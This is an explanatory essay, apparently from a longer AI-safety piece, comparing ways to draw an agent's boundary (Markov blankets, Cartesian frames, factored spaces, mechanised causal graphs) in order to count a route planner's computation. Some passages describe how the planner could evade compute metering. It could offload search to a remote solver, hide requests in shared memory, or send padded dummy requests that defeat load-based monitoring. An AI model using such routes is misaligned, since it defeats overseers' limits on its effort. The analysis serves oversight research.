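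### Finding a moving boundary in data

Beck and Ramstead offer a practical way to locate a boundary that moves. They see the difficulty as a system having too many possible blankets. If each element affects its neighbours, every element has a blanket at every moment, and the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of elements. Much of the earlier work on the free energy principle narrowed the choice by requiring an object to keep the same elements over time. That rules out flames and living cells, because matter passes through both. Beck and Ramstead drop this requirement and prefer the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

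Their algorithm starts from measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. It assumes that a few hidden variables drive all these measurements, with separate groups for the environment, the boundary and the inside. The next value of each hidden variable is a weighted sum of the present values, plus a constant and some noise. The algorithm fixes the weights between the inside and the environment at zero, which gives the hidden variables the structure of a Markov blanket.

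Each element is also labeled as environment, boundary or inside at each moment, and its label determines which group of hidden variables drives its measurements. Labels can change, so an object can travel through its surroundings or exchange matter with them. However, an element can't switch directly between environment and inside, because it must first become part of the boundary.

At the start, the labels and the hidden variables are unknown. The algorithm estimates the probability of each label from its current estimate of the hidden variables, re-estimates the hidden variables from those labels, and then adjusts the weights and the model's other parameters. It repeats this cycle many times. The method is called variational because it replaces an impractical exact calculation with the best approximation of a simpler form. Here, that form treats the labels, the hidden variables and the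 parameters as independent of one another.

Each solution's score is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data under the model, and needless complexity reduces it. Because the procedure can settle on a poor solution, Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and reported the run with the highest score. They judged the labels mainly by whether these matched what a person would naturally see.

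The first system was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. An older method that assumes a fixed boundary found a single object centred on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls were moving. The new algorithm had two common solutions. In the more common one, the swinging balls were the object, the nearly stationary balls were the environment, and balls briefly became the boundary during a collision. In the other, the stationary balls were the boundary, and a swinging ball was the object when it was on one side of them and the environment when it was on the other.

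The second was a burning fuse. The data were the fuel, oxidizer and temperature at 200 points and 800 moments, for 200 simulated flames. The best solutions labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary. In one example, the flame went out partway through and the object label disappeared at the same time. The hidden variables for the environment tracked the flame's position better than those for the inside, which mostly followed the heat released. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt fuse behind the flame as the object.

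The third was the Lorenz attractor, a set of equations for a point that circles two centres, switching between them at irregular intervals. The only measurement was the point's position. The algorithm labelled the point as object near one centre, as environment near the other, and as boundary on the way between them. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as something like a change of phase. But a single point has no inside, so a boundary in the algorithm's output is not evidence of an agent, or even of a separate thing.

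The fourth was a simulated cell made of particles that attract and repel one another. The model allowed for 11 objects and used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It labeled the membrane as a different object when the membrane grew rotating, whip-like structures, and eight particles near the nucleus kept changing labels. This would be a problem for counting compute, because a planner that reorganized its own code might be labeled a new object and its count would restart from zero.

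These results partly supply what Wentworth thought was missing, because the algorithm estimates where an object is as well as what separates it from its surroundings. But Beck and Ramstead say this version can't be relied on for prediction. It treats every departure from a weighted sum as noise, and its labels drift towards a uniform distribution without new data. It would probably work poorly on computer programs, since a single comparison can send a program down a completely different path.

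*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adapts the algorithm to product design by adding requirements. For example, a designer might specify how warm the outside of a cup should be, and the algorithm then lowers the score of any solution whose boundary doesn't meet that requirement. In one test, all 30 points on a simulated cup behaved almost identically, so the data gave no reason to prefer one boundary to another. Adding the requirements for an espresso cup produced a boundary of six points in all five runs, while adding those for a travel mug produced a boundary of three points in all five runs.

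In another test, Possati gradually raised the target for the outside temperature from 25 °C to 80 °C, using data from a simulated cup whose outside was about 83 °C. The boundary contained two points for every target up to 76 °C and 11 points at 80 °C.

Possati presents the simulations as an illustration of the theory, not as an empirical validation. The requirements alone determined the result of the first test, because nearly uniform data contain no surface to find. Still, the test shows how a purpose could be built into the mathematics. Someone who wants to limit search could penalize any boundary that leaves out the solver. The penalty would then place the solver inside, and the blanket would be used only to check that nothing bypasses the boundary.

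### A feature of the model or of the world

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that much of the writing on the free energy principle mistakes a modelling tool for a physical boundary. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be features of the system itself. In the soup simulation, Friston finds a blanket in a graph of the particles and then attributes it to the particles. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a reification fallacy, treating something abstract as if it were concrete.

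They use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the problem. A patient's spinal neurons can fire because the patient's brain sends a command or because a doctor's hammer strikes the knee, and their firing moves the leg. If we take the brain's command as the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is another parent of that child, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. If we take the spinal neurons as the internal state instead, the leg's movement is the child. Someone else could also move the leg by kicking it, so the kick is part of the blanket.

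Similarly, in the lorry example, the traffic is in the route's blanket because the route and the traffic both affect whether the lorry is late, but nobody would call the traffic a part of the planner or one of its ports.

The blanket also changes with the level of detail in the graph. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal neurons. In a graph that includes these steps, the hammer is no longer a direct cause of the neurons' firing and drops out of the blanket, even though nothing about the patient or the doctor has changed.

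Bruineberg and colleagues do not object to scientists using blankets as tools, but they claim that a blanket can reveal where an agent ends only with further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics does not justify. The journal published 35 commentaries on the article and a reply. One commentary argues that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary. It adds that a theory's auxiliary assumptions need not be arbitrary, and that relying on them does not make its boundaries mere tools.

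This reply is fair for metering, because an engineer can accept several boundaries and has good reasons for choosing one. But if the reply is right, the choice depends on the auxiliary assumptions, and someone counting the planner's operations needs those assumptions.

In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) accept that a mind can have several boundaries. They argue that the blankets around it are nested and exist at many scales, and that its boundary sometimes includes objects in the environment. Jakob Hohwy has used the same mathematics to defend the opposite view, that perception and action separate the mind from the world. Facchin considers it circular to use blankets to settle whether minds extend into tools. The disagreement between Hohwy and Kirchhoff and Kiverstein supports Facchin's view, because they use the same mathematics and so their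 disagreement must come from something else.

### The three tests applied to the route planner

Nested blankets are easy to find in the route planner. Suppose the planner consists of two processes that share its work equally and exchange results only through a queue. Suppose also that the planner and the solver communicate with each other, and with everything else, only through their ports. We can then draw at least three boundaries that no communication bypasses.

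| Line drawn around | Infiltration and exfiltration | Operations inside the line for one route |
|---|---|---|
| One of the planner's two processes | 0 | 5 × 10^11 |
| The whole planner | 0 | 10^12 |
| The planner and the solver | 0 | 1.001 × 10^15 |

The largest count is about 2,000 times the smallest, yet all three lines are perfect boundaries by Critch's measures. Markov blankets therefore do not single out one boundary.

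Beck and Ramstead's preference for simple descriptions might settle which boundary to use, but not necessarily correctly. In the simplest description, the planner and solver may be one object if the solver works only for the planner, but they are probably separate if it also serves a thousand other customers. Yet the planner's request sets off 10^15 operations in both cases, and someone who wants to limit search has the same reason to count them.

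Markov blankets also don't determine how many operations happen inside a boundary. Beck and Ramstead call two systems strongly equivalent if the histories of their boundaries have the same statistics, and weakly equivalent if their boundaries have the same long-run statistics or the systems earn reward at the same rate. Neither definition refers to what happens inside the boundary. A planner that searches and one that looks up the same answers in a table are therefore strongly equivalent if their messages match in content and timing.

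Timing does carry some information. If the searching planner takes an hour and the table takes a second, the histories of their ports differ, and an observer who knows the speed of the hardware can work out how many operations could fit in an hour. But this is only an upper limit, since a program can also spend the hour waiting.

Critch's measures have the same limitation because they count bits of influence that bypass the ports. A single leaked bit could result from one operation or from 10^15. When the planner calls the solver normally, the request is an action and the reply is a perception, so infiltration and exfiltration stay at zero however much the solver computes.

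That also determines whether the account holds up when the agent acts to change its count. If the boundary encloses only the planner, the planner can send nearly all of its search out through its ports, and the boundary will look as sound as before.

The measures would respond if the planner tried to hide its requests. Suppose an engineer charges the planner for every request that leaves through its output port, and the planner avoids the charge by leaving requests in shared memory, where the solver reads them directly. The planner's memory would then help predict the solver's next state even given everything in the ports, so exfiltration would rise above zero. Critch's measures could therefore help check that a boundary drawn for other reasons has no unrecorded channels across it.

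But calculating them for a real machine would be difficult. Conditioning on just 30 bits of the planner's memory means distinguishing about a billion states, and estimating from raw counts would require observing most of them repeatedly. Any workable check would have to use a simplified description, and the planner could exploit that to hide its link to the solver. If an engineer records only how busy each machine is, the planner can send the solver a request every minute, using dummy problems of the same size when it has nothing to ask. The solver would be equally busy whatever the planner was doing, and an algorithm using those records would have no basis for putting the two inside the same boundary.

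## Drawing the boundary with Cartesian frames

The theory of Cartesian frames starts with choices. We list what the agent could do and what state its environment could be in, and write down the world that results from each combination. Whatever appears among the agent's options is inside the boundary, and the theory has exact rules for moving the boundary. To find a Markov blanket, by contrast, we start with variables and look for a set that separates some of them from the rest.

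### A table of options and worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues define a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, and E is the set of states the environment could be in. The dot is a function that takes an option a and a state e and returns a world, a · e. The definition contains no probabilities or goals, so it describes what the agent could do but doesn't specify what it will do.

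Suppose a northern road and a southern road both lead to tomorrow's deliveries, and the route planner has four options. It can plan a northern route on its own machine, plan a southern route on its own machine, call the remote solver and follow its answer, or call the solver and take the other road. The last option makes sense if the solver's other customers are likely to crowd the road it picks. The environment has four possible states, because the traffic can be light or heavy and the solver's answer can be north or south.

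For now, a world consists of the road the lorry takes, the traffic, and the answer the solver gives or would have given. Each cell below shows only the road, because the column heading gives the traffic and the answer.

| | Light traffic, answer north | Light traffic, answer south | Heavy traffic, answer north | Heavy traffic, answer south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a northern route locally | North | North | North | North |
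| Plan a southern route locally | South | South | South | South |
| Call the solver, follow its answer | North | South | North | South |
| Call the solver, take the other road | South | North | South | North |

Each row is a policy for the whole job, not a single step. The planner makes the call before it has the solver's answer, but the policy "follow its answer" covers both cases. Garrabrant chose this design deliberately. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) sets out to derive inputs, outputs and time from the table, whereas the standard agent-environment loop starts with them.

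### What the planner can ensure and what it can observe

A property of the world, such as "the lorry takes the northern road", corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. An agent can ensure a property if at least one row contains only worlds with that property. It can prevent the property if at least one row contains no such worlds, and it controls the property if it can do both.

The planner controls which road the lorry takes, because it can ensure the northern road by planning a northern route locally and prevent it by planning a southern one. It also controls whether the road matches the solver's answer, since it can follow the answer or choose the other road. It can't ensure light traffic, because every row includes cells with heavy traffic.

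A frame only records which facts the planner can force to be true, so these definitions don't require us to decide whether the planner's output is the request to the solver, the finished route or the lorry's turn at the junction.

An agent can observe a property if it can make any of its choices depend on that property. More exactly, for any two options *a* and *b*, there must be an option that produces the same world as *a* whenever the property holds and the same world as *b* whenever it doesn't.

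The planner can observe whether the solver's answer is north. If a and b are the two local options, the planner needs an option that leads north when the answer is north and south when it is south, and following the answer does that. The other pairs work too, because the table contains all four ways of assigning a road to each answer. But the planner can't observe the traffic, because no option in the table leads north in light traffic and south in heavy traffic regardless of the solver's answer. A single missing option of this kind is enough to make a property unobservable.

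Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same property, provided the environment has at least one possible state. For example, the planner controls which road the lorry takes. If it could also observe this, it would need an option that takes the southern road whenever the lorry takes the northern one, which is impossible. An agent with a single option observes everything, but only because it has no choices that could depend on what it observes. An agent whose environment has a single state controls every property that varies across its options and can observe none of them.

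### A player and a team

The same set of worlds can have many frames. Rohin Shah gives the example of a sports team in his summary of the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*. The agent in a match can be the whole team, with the pitch and the opposing team as its environment, or it can be one player, whose environment also includes the player's teammates.

Shah also shows that we can lose information when we go from a team to its members. Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the world records only whether anyone has pressed it. As a team, they have two options (press or don't press) and the environment has one state. In Alice's frame, the environment has two states, because Bob may or may not press the button. Bob's frame is identical. We can't recover the team's frame from these two, because Alice's and Bob's frames would look the same if a third person, Charlie, could also press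 the button. We could recover it if the world recorded who pressed the button.

Similarly, if a world records only that the solver ran, we can't tell from the planner's frame whether another customer could also have started it.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two ways for one agent to be a subagent of another. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, as the planner would if the firm banned it from calling the solver and only the two local rows remained. A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team, and its teammates' choices are part of its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can get from an agent to any of its subagents by first removing options and then moving some of the remaining choice into the environment.

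### Moving a choice across the boundary

Externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. We first sort the agent's options into groups. If B is the set of groups, the new frame is:

External(C) = (A/B, B × E, ⋆), where q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e

Here, A/B is the set of all functions q that pick one option from each group. The environment now determines both its old state e and which group b applies, and the agent has already settled what it will do in each group.

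Suppose we externalize the planner's choice between searching locally and calling the solver. This splits its options into two groups of two. A new option specifies one local option and one remote option, such as "plan a northern route if the search is local, and follow the solver's answer if it is remote", so there are 2 × 2 = 4 new options. A new environment state combines a group with one of the four old states, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 new states. In the state "remote, light traffic, answer south", the example option sends the lorry south.

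The agent in this frame is the part of the planner that picks a route once something else has decided where the search will run. Garrabrant and colleagues also define a companion operation in which the agent chooses only between local and remote, so it has two options. The environment has 4 × 4 = 16 states, because it now includes the policy for picking a route within each group.

Internalizing moves part of the environment into the agent. We sort the environment's states into groups, call the set of groups F, and form:

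Internal(C) = (F × A, E/F, ⋆), where (f, a) ⋆ q = a · q(f)

Suppose we internalize the solver's answer. The old environment states fall into two groups, two states where the answer is north and two where it is south. Each new option pairs an answer with one of the planner's old options, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 options. Each new environment state consists of one old state from each group, so it specifies the traffic for each answer, and there are 2 × 2 = 4 such states. In two of them, the traffic is light for one answer and heavy for the other, because the definition allows the rest of the environment to respond to whatever has moved into the agent.

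| Frame | Options | Environment states | Does the agent control the road? | What can the agent do with the solver's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 4 | 4 | Yes | Observe it |
| Choice of where to search externalized | 4 | 8 | No | Neither observe nor control it |
| Choice of route within each group externalized | 2 | 16 | No | Neither observe nor control it |
| Solver's answer internalized | 8 | 4 | Yes | Control it |

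As the table shows, the main advantage of Cartesian frames over the other ways of drawing a boundary considered so far is that we can calculate what changes when the boundary moves. Moving the solver's answer inside the boundary turns it from something the planner learns into something the enlarged agent decides. If we move the choice of where to search outside the boundary, the agent loses its control of the road, because a remote search makes the road depend on the answer. Critch's infiltration measure would quantify how much a given boundary leaks, but not how the agent's powers differ between two boundaries that don't leak. Shah welcomed the theory for this reason, writing that people in AI safety had discussed where to draw the line around an agent for quite a while without a nice way to formalize it.

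The two operations do not always undo each other. To see why, we need a test for when two frames count as the same. Garrabrant and colleagues call frames biextensionally equivalent if they match, ignoring labels, after we merge identical rows and identical columns. For example, the frame with the solver's answer internalized has eight options but only four distinct rows. If the agent sets the answer to north, planning a northern route locally and following the solver's answer lead to the same worlds.

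If we internalize the solver's answer and then externalize it again, the agent has 4 × 4 = 16 options, because it picks one of the planner's four old options for each answer. Only four of these are distinct, so merging the duplicates gives back the original frame. If we do the same with the traffic, the agent also has 16 options, but they are all distinct. It can now follow one policy in light traffic and another in heavy traffic, so it can observe the traffic in this model, even though the planner receives no traffic report. Internalizing and then externalizing a property restores the original frame exactly when the agent could already observe that property. An engineer who moves a component into the agent and back out could therefore end up with a model of a more capable planner than the real one.

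Externalizing can also represent the passage of time. Shah's example is a chess game in which Alice moves first. When the game starts, she can't make all her choices depend on Bob's first move, because her own first move comes before it. Once we externalize her first move, she can observe Bob's reply when making the rest of her choices. As the game goes on, she controls less and can observe more.

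The planner's notes file raises the same issue. In a frame that covers only Tuesday, the environment has already settled Sunday's search, but in a frame that covers the whole week, that search is one of the planner's choices. The two frames are compatible, since externalizing the earlier choices turns the weekly frame into the Tuesday one, but the theory has no rule for which of them a meter should use.

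### Dividing objects and factoring states

Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) distinguishes two ways to separate an agent from its environment. Suppose the world is a collection of objects, each of which can be in various states. A boundary, as most people picture it, divides the objects into those inside the agent and those outside it. A frame instead factors the world's possible states, which means finding two features of the world that can vary independently and together determine everything about it. One feature describes the agent and the other describes the environment.

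Every division of the objects gives a way of factoring the states, because we can take the state of the inside objects as one feature and the state of the outside objects as the other. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the world consists of two memory cells, each holding 0 or 1. The only way to divide these objects is to put one cell inside and the other outside. But there are three ways to factor the four possible states into two features:

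- the value of the first cell and the value of the second
- the value of the first cell and whether the two cells match
- the value of the second cell and whether the two cells match

Each pair of features determines the whole state, and all four combinations of their values are possible. But whether the two cells match is not located in either cell, so drawing a boundary around objects could not pick out an agent that controls it.

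Garrabrant prefers frames for the practical reason that some agents have no physical boundary. We can say which atoms belong to an animal, but a gene, a meme or an algorithm can exist in many places at once. Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones, and wants a theory that can describe them.

The route planner is an algorithm, so this affects how we count its computation. Suppose the firm runs an identical copy on a standby machine, and the solver runs another to predict the planner's next request. If all three copies receive the same inputs, they compute the same result. A frame whose agent is the algorithm has one option for each possible result, and all three machines carry out that option. As with Emmy's identical robots, including every copy multiplies the count, here by three. It isn't obvious that an effort penalty should use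 the larger count, since the planner did not request the other copies.

Critch agreed with these distinctions but not with the names. He wanted to keep using "boundary" for things like social boundaries, which are hard to describe as a division of particles. He proposed calling a division of objects a "partition" and a division of states a "factorization", so that "boundary" could apply to either. Garrabrant agreed completely and said he was not happy with any of the language in the post, though he did not plan to rename Cartesian frames.

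Garrabrant wrote that his later work had largely been an attempt to discover "the one true underlying factorization" of the world, but that he no longer thought things would be that simple. We may instead need several frames that don't all come from dividing up the same set of basic parts.

The theory therefore has no way to single out one boundary. Every frame has a dual, which we get by swapping the rows and columns. In the dual of the planner's frame, the traffic and the solver are the agent and the planner is the environment, and this frame is just as valid mathematically. Shah builds a frame in which the agent is the Earth's atmosphere, which can either trap sunlight or not, but he says we shouldn't model the atmosphere as an agent. He also warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

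Whoever builds the table also has to choose which options to list. The planner is an ordinary program, so given the same inputs and internal state it will always do the same thing. The other rows describe what it could have done in some looser sense, and they might or might not include writing a new program. Shah notes that a frame takes choice as fundamental and so can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws.

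### When the worlds leave out the computation

So far, a world has consisted of the road, the traffic and the solver's answer. Suppose the planner can also copy a northern route from its notes file using 10^3 operations, instead of finding one through a local search of 10^15 operations. Both options lead to the same worlds, so their rows are identical and biextensional equivalence merges them. This is reasonable if we only care about where the lorry goes, but it removes the difference in computation that an effort penalty is supposed to measure.

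If the description of a world includes the number of operations on each machine, the two rows differ and no longer merge. Garrabrant's *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020) works through a similar case, in which an AI has to say whether a number is prime. The AI can do the calculation, which makes it hot, and then give the right or the wrong answer. It can also skip the calculation and answer "prime" or "not prime", either staying cool or wasting energy and getting hot.

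If the worlds leave out the temperature, the AI can observe whether the number is prime, because it has an option that answers "prime" when the number is prime and "not prime" when it isn't. It can't observe this if the worlds include the temperature, because it would then need an option that chooses between the two answers it can give without thinking, depending on whether the number is prime. That option would have to give the right answer and stay cool, and the AI has no option that does both.

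Recording operations has the same effect on the route planner. Before, the planner could observe the solver's answer because following it matched one local option when the answer was north and the other when it was south. With operations recorded, following the answer no longer matches either option, because it shifts most of the computation to the solver's machine.

This is a minor drawback, because we can use both descriptions. If we delete the operation counts from every cell of the detailed table, we get the coarser one. An engineer could use the coarser table to work out what the planner can learn, and the detailed one to work out how many operations the learning takes.

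Recording operations also lets us define an effort limit exactly, as the removal of every row that could exceed it. Of the original four options, a limit of 10^13 operations on the planner's machine leaves only the two that call the solver, and a limit of 10^15 across both machines leaves only the two local ones.

The detailed table also shows which agents a penalty could influence. The original planner can choose between the local and remote counts. But if we externalize the choice of where to search, the environment's state determines the count, and none of the agent's four options changes it. A penalty on that smaller agent would lower its score in some states without giving it a reason to search less.

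However, we can't determine whose operations they are just by recording them, and the two limits above differ only because we chose to add up different entries. Also, if the firm can't see how much the solver computes, the table's figure for the solver will be a guess.

Treating choice as fundamental creates another difficulty. A row can include the computation that an option involves, but not the computation the planner uses to select that row. Suppose the planner spends 10^9 operations deciding whether to search locally or call the solver. We can include these operations by replacing the original rows with more detailed ones, such as "spend 10^9 operations deciding, then call the solver". But then the planner must have selected that row over "call the solver immediately", and the table leaves out whatever computation that selection took. For a program with a fixed way of deciding, we could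 record every operation it performs from start to finish. This gives the right total for the machine, but we get it by watching the program run rather than from the theory of frames.

The theory also doesn't settle what to do when the planner changes its own situation. Suppose the planner writes a scheduling script on Monday that will call the solver for the rest of the week. In a frame that starts on Tuesday, the script and the solver both belong to the environment. In one that starts on Monday, writing the script is one of the planner's options, and the solver's operations are among its consequences. If the frame starts early enough, then, the planner can't shed responsibility by handing over control. But that frame also includes everything else the script affects, so we still need a rule for which consequences to count.

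### Factored spaces and other later work

Little work since 2023 seems to develop Cartesian frames directly. Garrabrant wrote in 2022 that he cared more about finite factored sets, a related theory in which every possible world is a combination of independent factors. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) recast that theory as an alternative to causal graphs.

Their main complaint is that causal graphs handle exact calculations badly. Suppose a gauge shows the average load on ten machines, with a small random error. If we know the average, the individual loads don't help us predict the gauge's reading. The average also doesn't help if we know the individual loads, because we can calculate it from them. Under the rules for inferring independence from a causal graph, these two facts together would imply that the gauge's reading is independent of the loads, which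 is false. So no causal graph containing all these variables can represent exactly the independences that hold.

A factored space avoids this by starting with independent factors and treating every other variable as a function of them. The history of a variable is, roughly, the smallest set of factors that determines it. In the gauge example, the factors could be the ten loads and the random error, if these are all independent. The history of the average is then the ten loads, and the history of the reading is all eleven factors. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. Knowing something about the world can make factors dependent, and the definition of a history has to allow for this. For example, once we know that a lorry was late, its route and the traffic are no longer independent.

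Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues prove that structural independence holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The result also applies to quantities calculated from other variables, which helps with Wentworth's suggestion that a blanket could be something like "the contents of whichever ports the planner is using now". A causal graph may have no suitable node for that quantity, but in a factored space it is a variable like any other.

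The theory still doesn't choose a boundary. Any probability distribution has a trivial factored space model with only one factor, which doesn't separate an agent from its environment, and the same distribution may have many other models. Garrabrant also acknowledged in 2022 that finite factored sets couldn't express the direction of a dependence between two parts of the world, and we need that direction to tell a request from a reply.

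*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps the division into actions and observations and adds the probabilities that Cartesian frames lack. In its model, the universe consists of an agent and an environment that together generate a single stream of actions and observations. The agent estimates the consequences of an action from the probabilities of different outcomes given that it takes that action. The paper adopts this approach partly because current AI models learn such conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal interventions. The agent can use these probabilities to choose between its options, but the model assumes that the stream is already divided into actions and observations. To apply it to the route planner, we would first have to decide whether a call to the solver is an action or part of the planner's own thinking.

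## Finding the agent by causal intervention

A Cartesian frame starts with a list of the agent's options, so anyone who builds one has already decided what the agent is. Kenton and colleagues propose finding the agent by experiment instead. A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to affect the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

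The rock shows why observation is not enough. An older definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues calls a system an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by assuming it has a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition may count the rock as an agent, since its size is ideal for blocking the pipe.

### Giving each rule its own node

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and U records whether the mouse gets it. The causal graph is D → X → U.

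A mechanised causal graph adds a node, called a mechanism, for the rule that sets each variable. The mechanism of X contains the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U contains the cheese probability q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can then change a rule and see whether other rules change in response.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
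|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A mouse that knows about these changes will switch sides when only p or only q changes. The graph therefore has arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D. These arrows run opposite to those between the variables, because the mouse bases its choice on what the choice will lead to. A rock that always slid to the right would do so in all four rows, so its mechanism would have no incoming arrows.

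The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Suppose it plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. If the experimenter changes the ice for every round, the mouse can adapt, so this counts as an intervention on a mechanism. If the experimenter pushes the mouse to the left in a single round after it has finished learning, this changes X but gives the mouse no chance to adjust its policy.

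### From experiments to a diagram of agents

Kenton and colleagues' discovery algorithm builds the mechanised graph from experiments like these. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, it holds everything else fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other changes too. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second.

This can take many experiments. If each of the six nodes in the mouse example had only two settings, there would be 30 ordered pairs of nodes and 16 ways to fix the other four, so up to 480 comparisons. Ten variables and their ten mechanisms make 20 nodes, which could require about 100 million comparisons. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist, though these usually need stronger assumptions.

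The algorithm then separates what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. It first checks whether the agent's response to a change in a variable's mechanism remains when that variable's effects are removed. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so its response to p was only a means of getting cheese. Its response to q remains, because U has no effects to remove. The second check is whether the response disappears when the mouse's choice stops affecting its position, as it should if the mouse was responding because of what its choice could achieve. The response to q passes this check too. The algorithm marks an arrow that passes both checks as terminal.

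A labelling algorithm turns the result into a game graph, which shows who decides what and for which goal. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism. It is a utility, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, D is the mouse's decision and U is its utility.

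A third algorithm translates a game graph back into a mechanised graph. It gives every variable a mechanism, then draws an arrow into each decision's mechanism from every mechanism that could matter for making that decision well. An arrow is terminal if it comes from the mechanism of one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect that utility without going through another of the agent's utilities.

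The discovery algorithm needs experiments that can set every variable and every mechanism. Kenton and colleagues prove that discovery followed by labelling gives the correct game graph under five further assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utility, and no two agents share a utility.
- Every agent chooses the best available response in every situation.
- Agents always break ties in the same way, so they never change policy without a reason.
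- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
- The experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its parents.

Under the same assumptions, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and labelling the result returns the original game graph. Going from a mechanised graph to a game graph and back also requires that every mechanism with incoming arrows have at least one that is terminal, because a game graph cannot represent a rule that responds to other rules but is not a decision.

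The assumption that agents do not share a utility is the most restrictive of these in practice. If a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, the labelling algorithm reports one agent instead of two.

### Mistakes that the mechanisms expose

Kenton and colleagues use the method to correct several earlier diagrams of AI systems. One shows a content recommender, which might push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. To prevent this, earlier work proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks, and the ordinary diagram showed no incentive to change users' opinions. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the model's predictions, and the system adapts its policy to the new predictions. The proposal's safety therefore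 depends on how developers build the user model, which the ordinary diagram leaves out.

Another example is the actor-critic system, in which the critic predicts rewards and the actor follows its predictions. Paul Christiano had pointed out that a plausible diagram with the critic as the only agent implies that the system is not trying to influence the world. The mechanised graph has two agents. If actions begin to affect the world differently, the critic's rule changes in direct response, and the actor's rule changes because the critic's has. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a simpler diagram with a single agent was also accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved it.

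The method also clarifies what happens when a human can override an agent's actions. An earlier diagram could be read to mean that the agent knew about each override before it acted. In the mechanised graph, the agent's policy adapts to how overriding works, but the agent doesn't see individual overrides in advance.

These corrections are useful, but they come from reasoning about what experiments would find. Kenton and colleagues did not run the procedure on a working AI system.

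### The route planner and its remote solver

Suppose the route planner requests either the shortest or the longest route from the remote solver, and the route the solver returns determines the firm's profit. The graph is request → route → profit. The firm currently earns a fixed fee per delivery and pays for fuel, so the planner requests the shortest route. An engineer then changes the contract so that the firm earns more for every extra kilometre, and makes the new terms available to both programs.

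The planner starts requesting the longest route. The lorry's route changes too, but it could do so whether or not the solver's rule has changed. To test the rule, the engineer fixes the request at "shortest" and switches between the two contracts. If the solver only minimizes what it is given, it returns the same route under both. The request is then a decision, profit is the planner's utility, and the route is a chance variable, so the solver is part of the planner's environment.

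Now suppose the solver is replaced by a remote agent that pursues the firm's profit. Although the request is still fixed at "shortest", the remote agent returns a longer route under the new contract. Its rule has adapted to the contract, so the route is now a decision. But the planner and the remote agent share a utility, so the labelling algorithm treats them as one agent. If the remote agent instead earned a commission for sending lorries over toll roads, it would respond to changes in the commission, and the algorithm would identify two agents.

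The method doesn't count operations. The last column below adds the assumption that an agent's operations are those of the machines that make its decisions.

| What runs on the remote machine | Label for the route | Agents found | Operations attributed to the planner's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solver that minimizes what it is given | Chance | One, the planner | 10^12 |
| An agent that pursues the firm's profit | Decision | One, the planner and remote agent together | 1.001 × 10^15 |
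| An agent that pursues toll commissions | Decision | Two | 10^12 |

The remote machine performs 10^15 operations in every row. The labels are useful for assigning responsibility, because an investigator would want to know about the commissions, but they are much less useful for limiting search. The obedient solver uses all its computation on the planner's request, yet its operations don't count because it has no goal of its own to adapt to.

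Whether several adaptive systems act as one agent can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well a model with one agent per country predicted the results. The model worked well when each country used the median vote, with an average error of 0.142, compared with 1.248 for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645.

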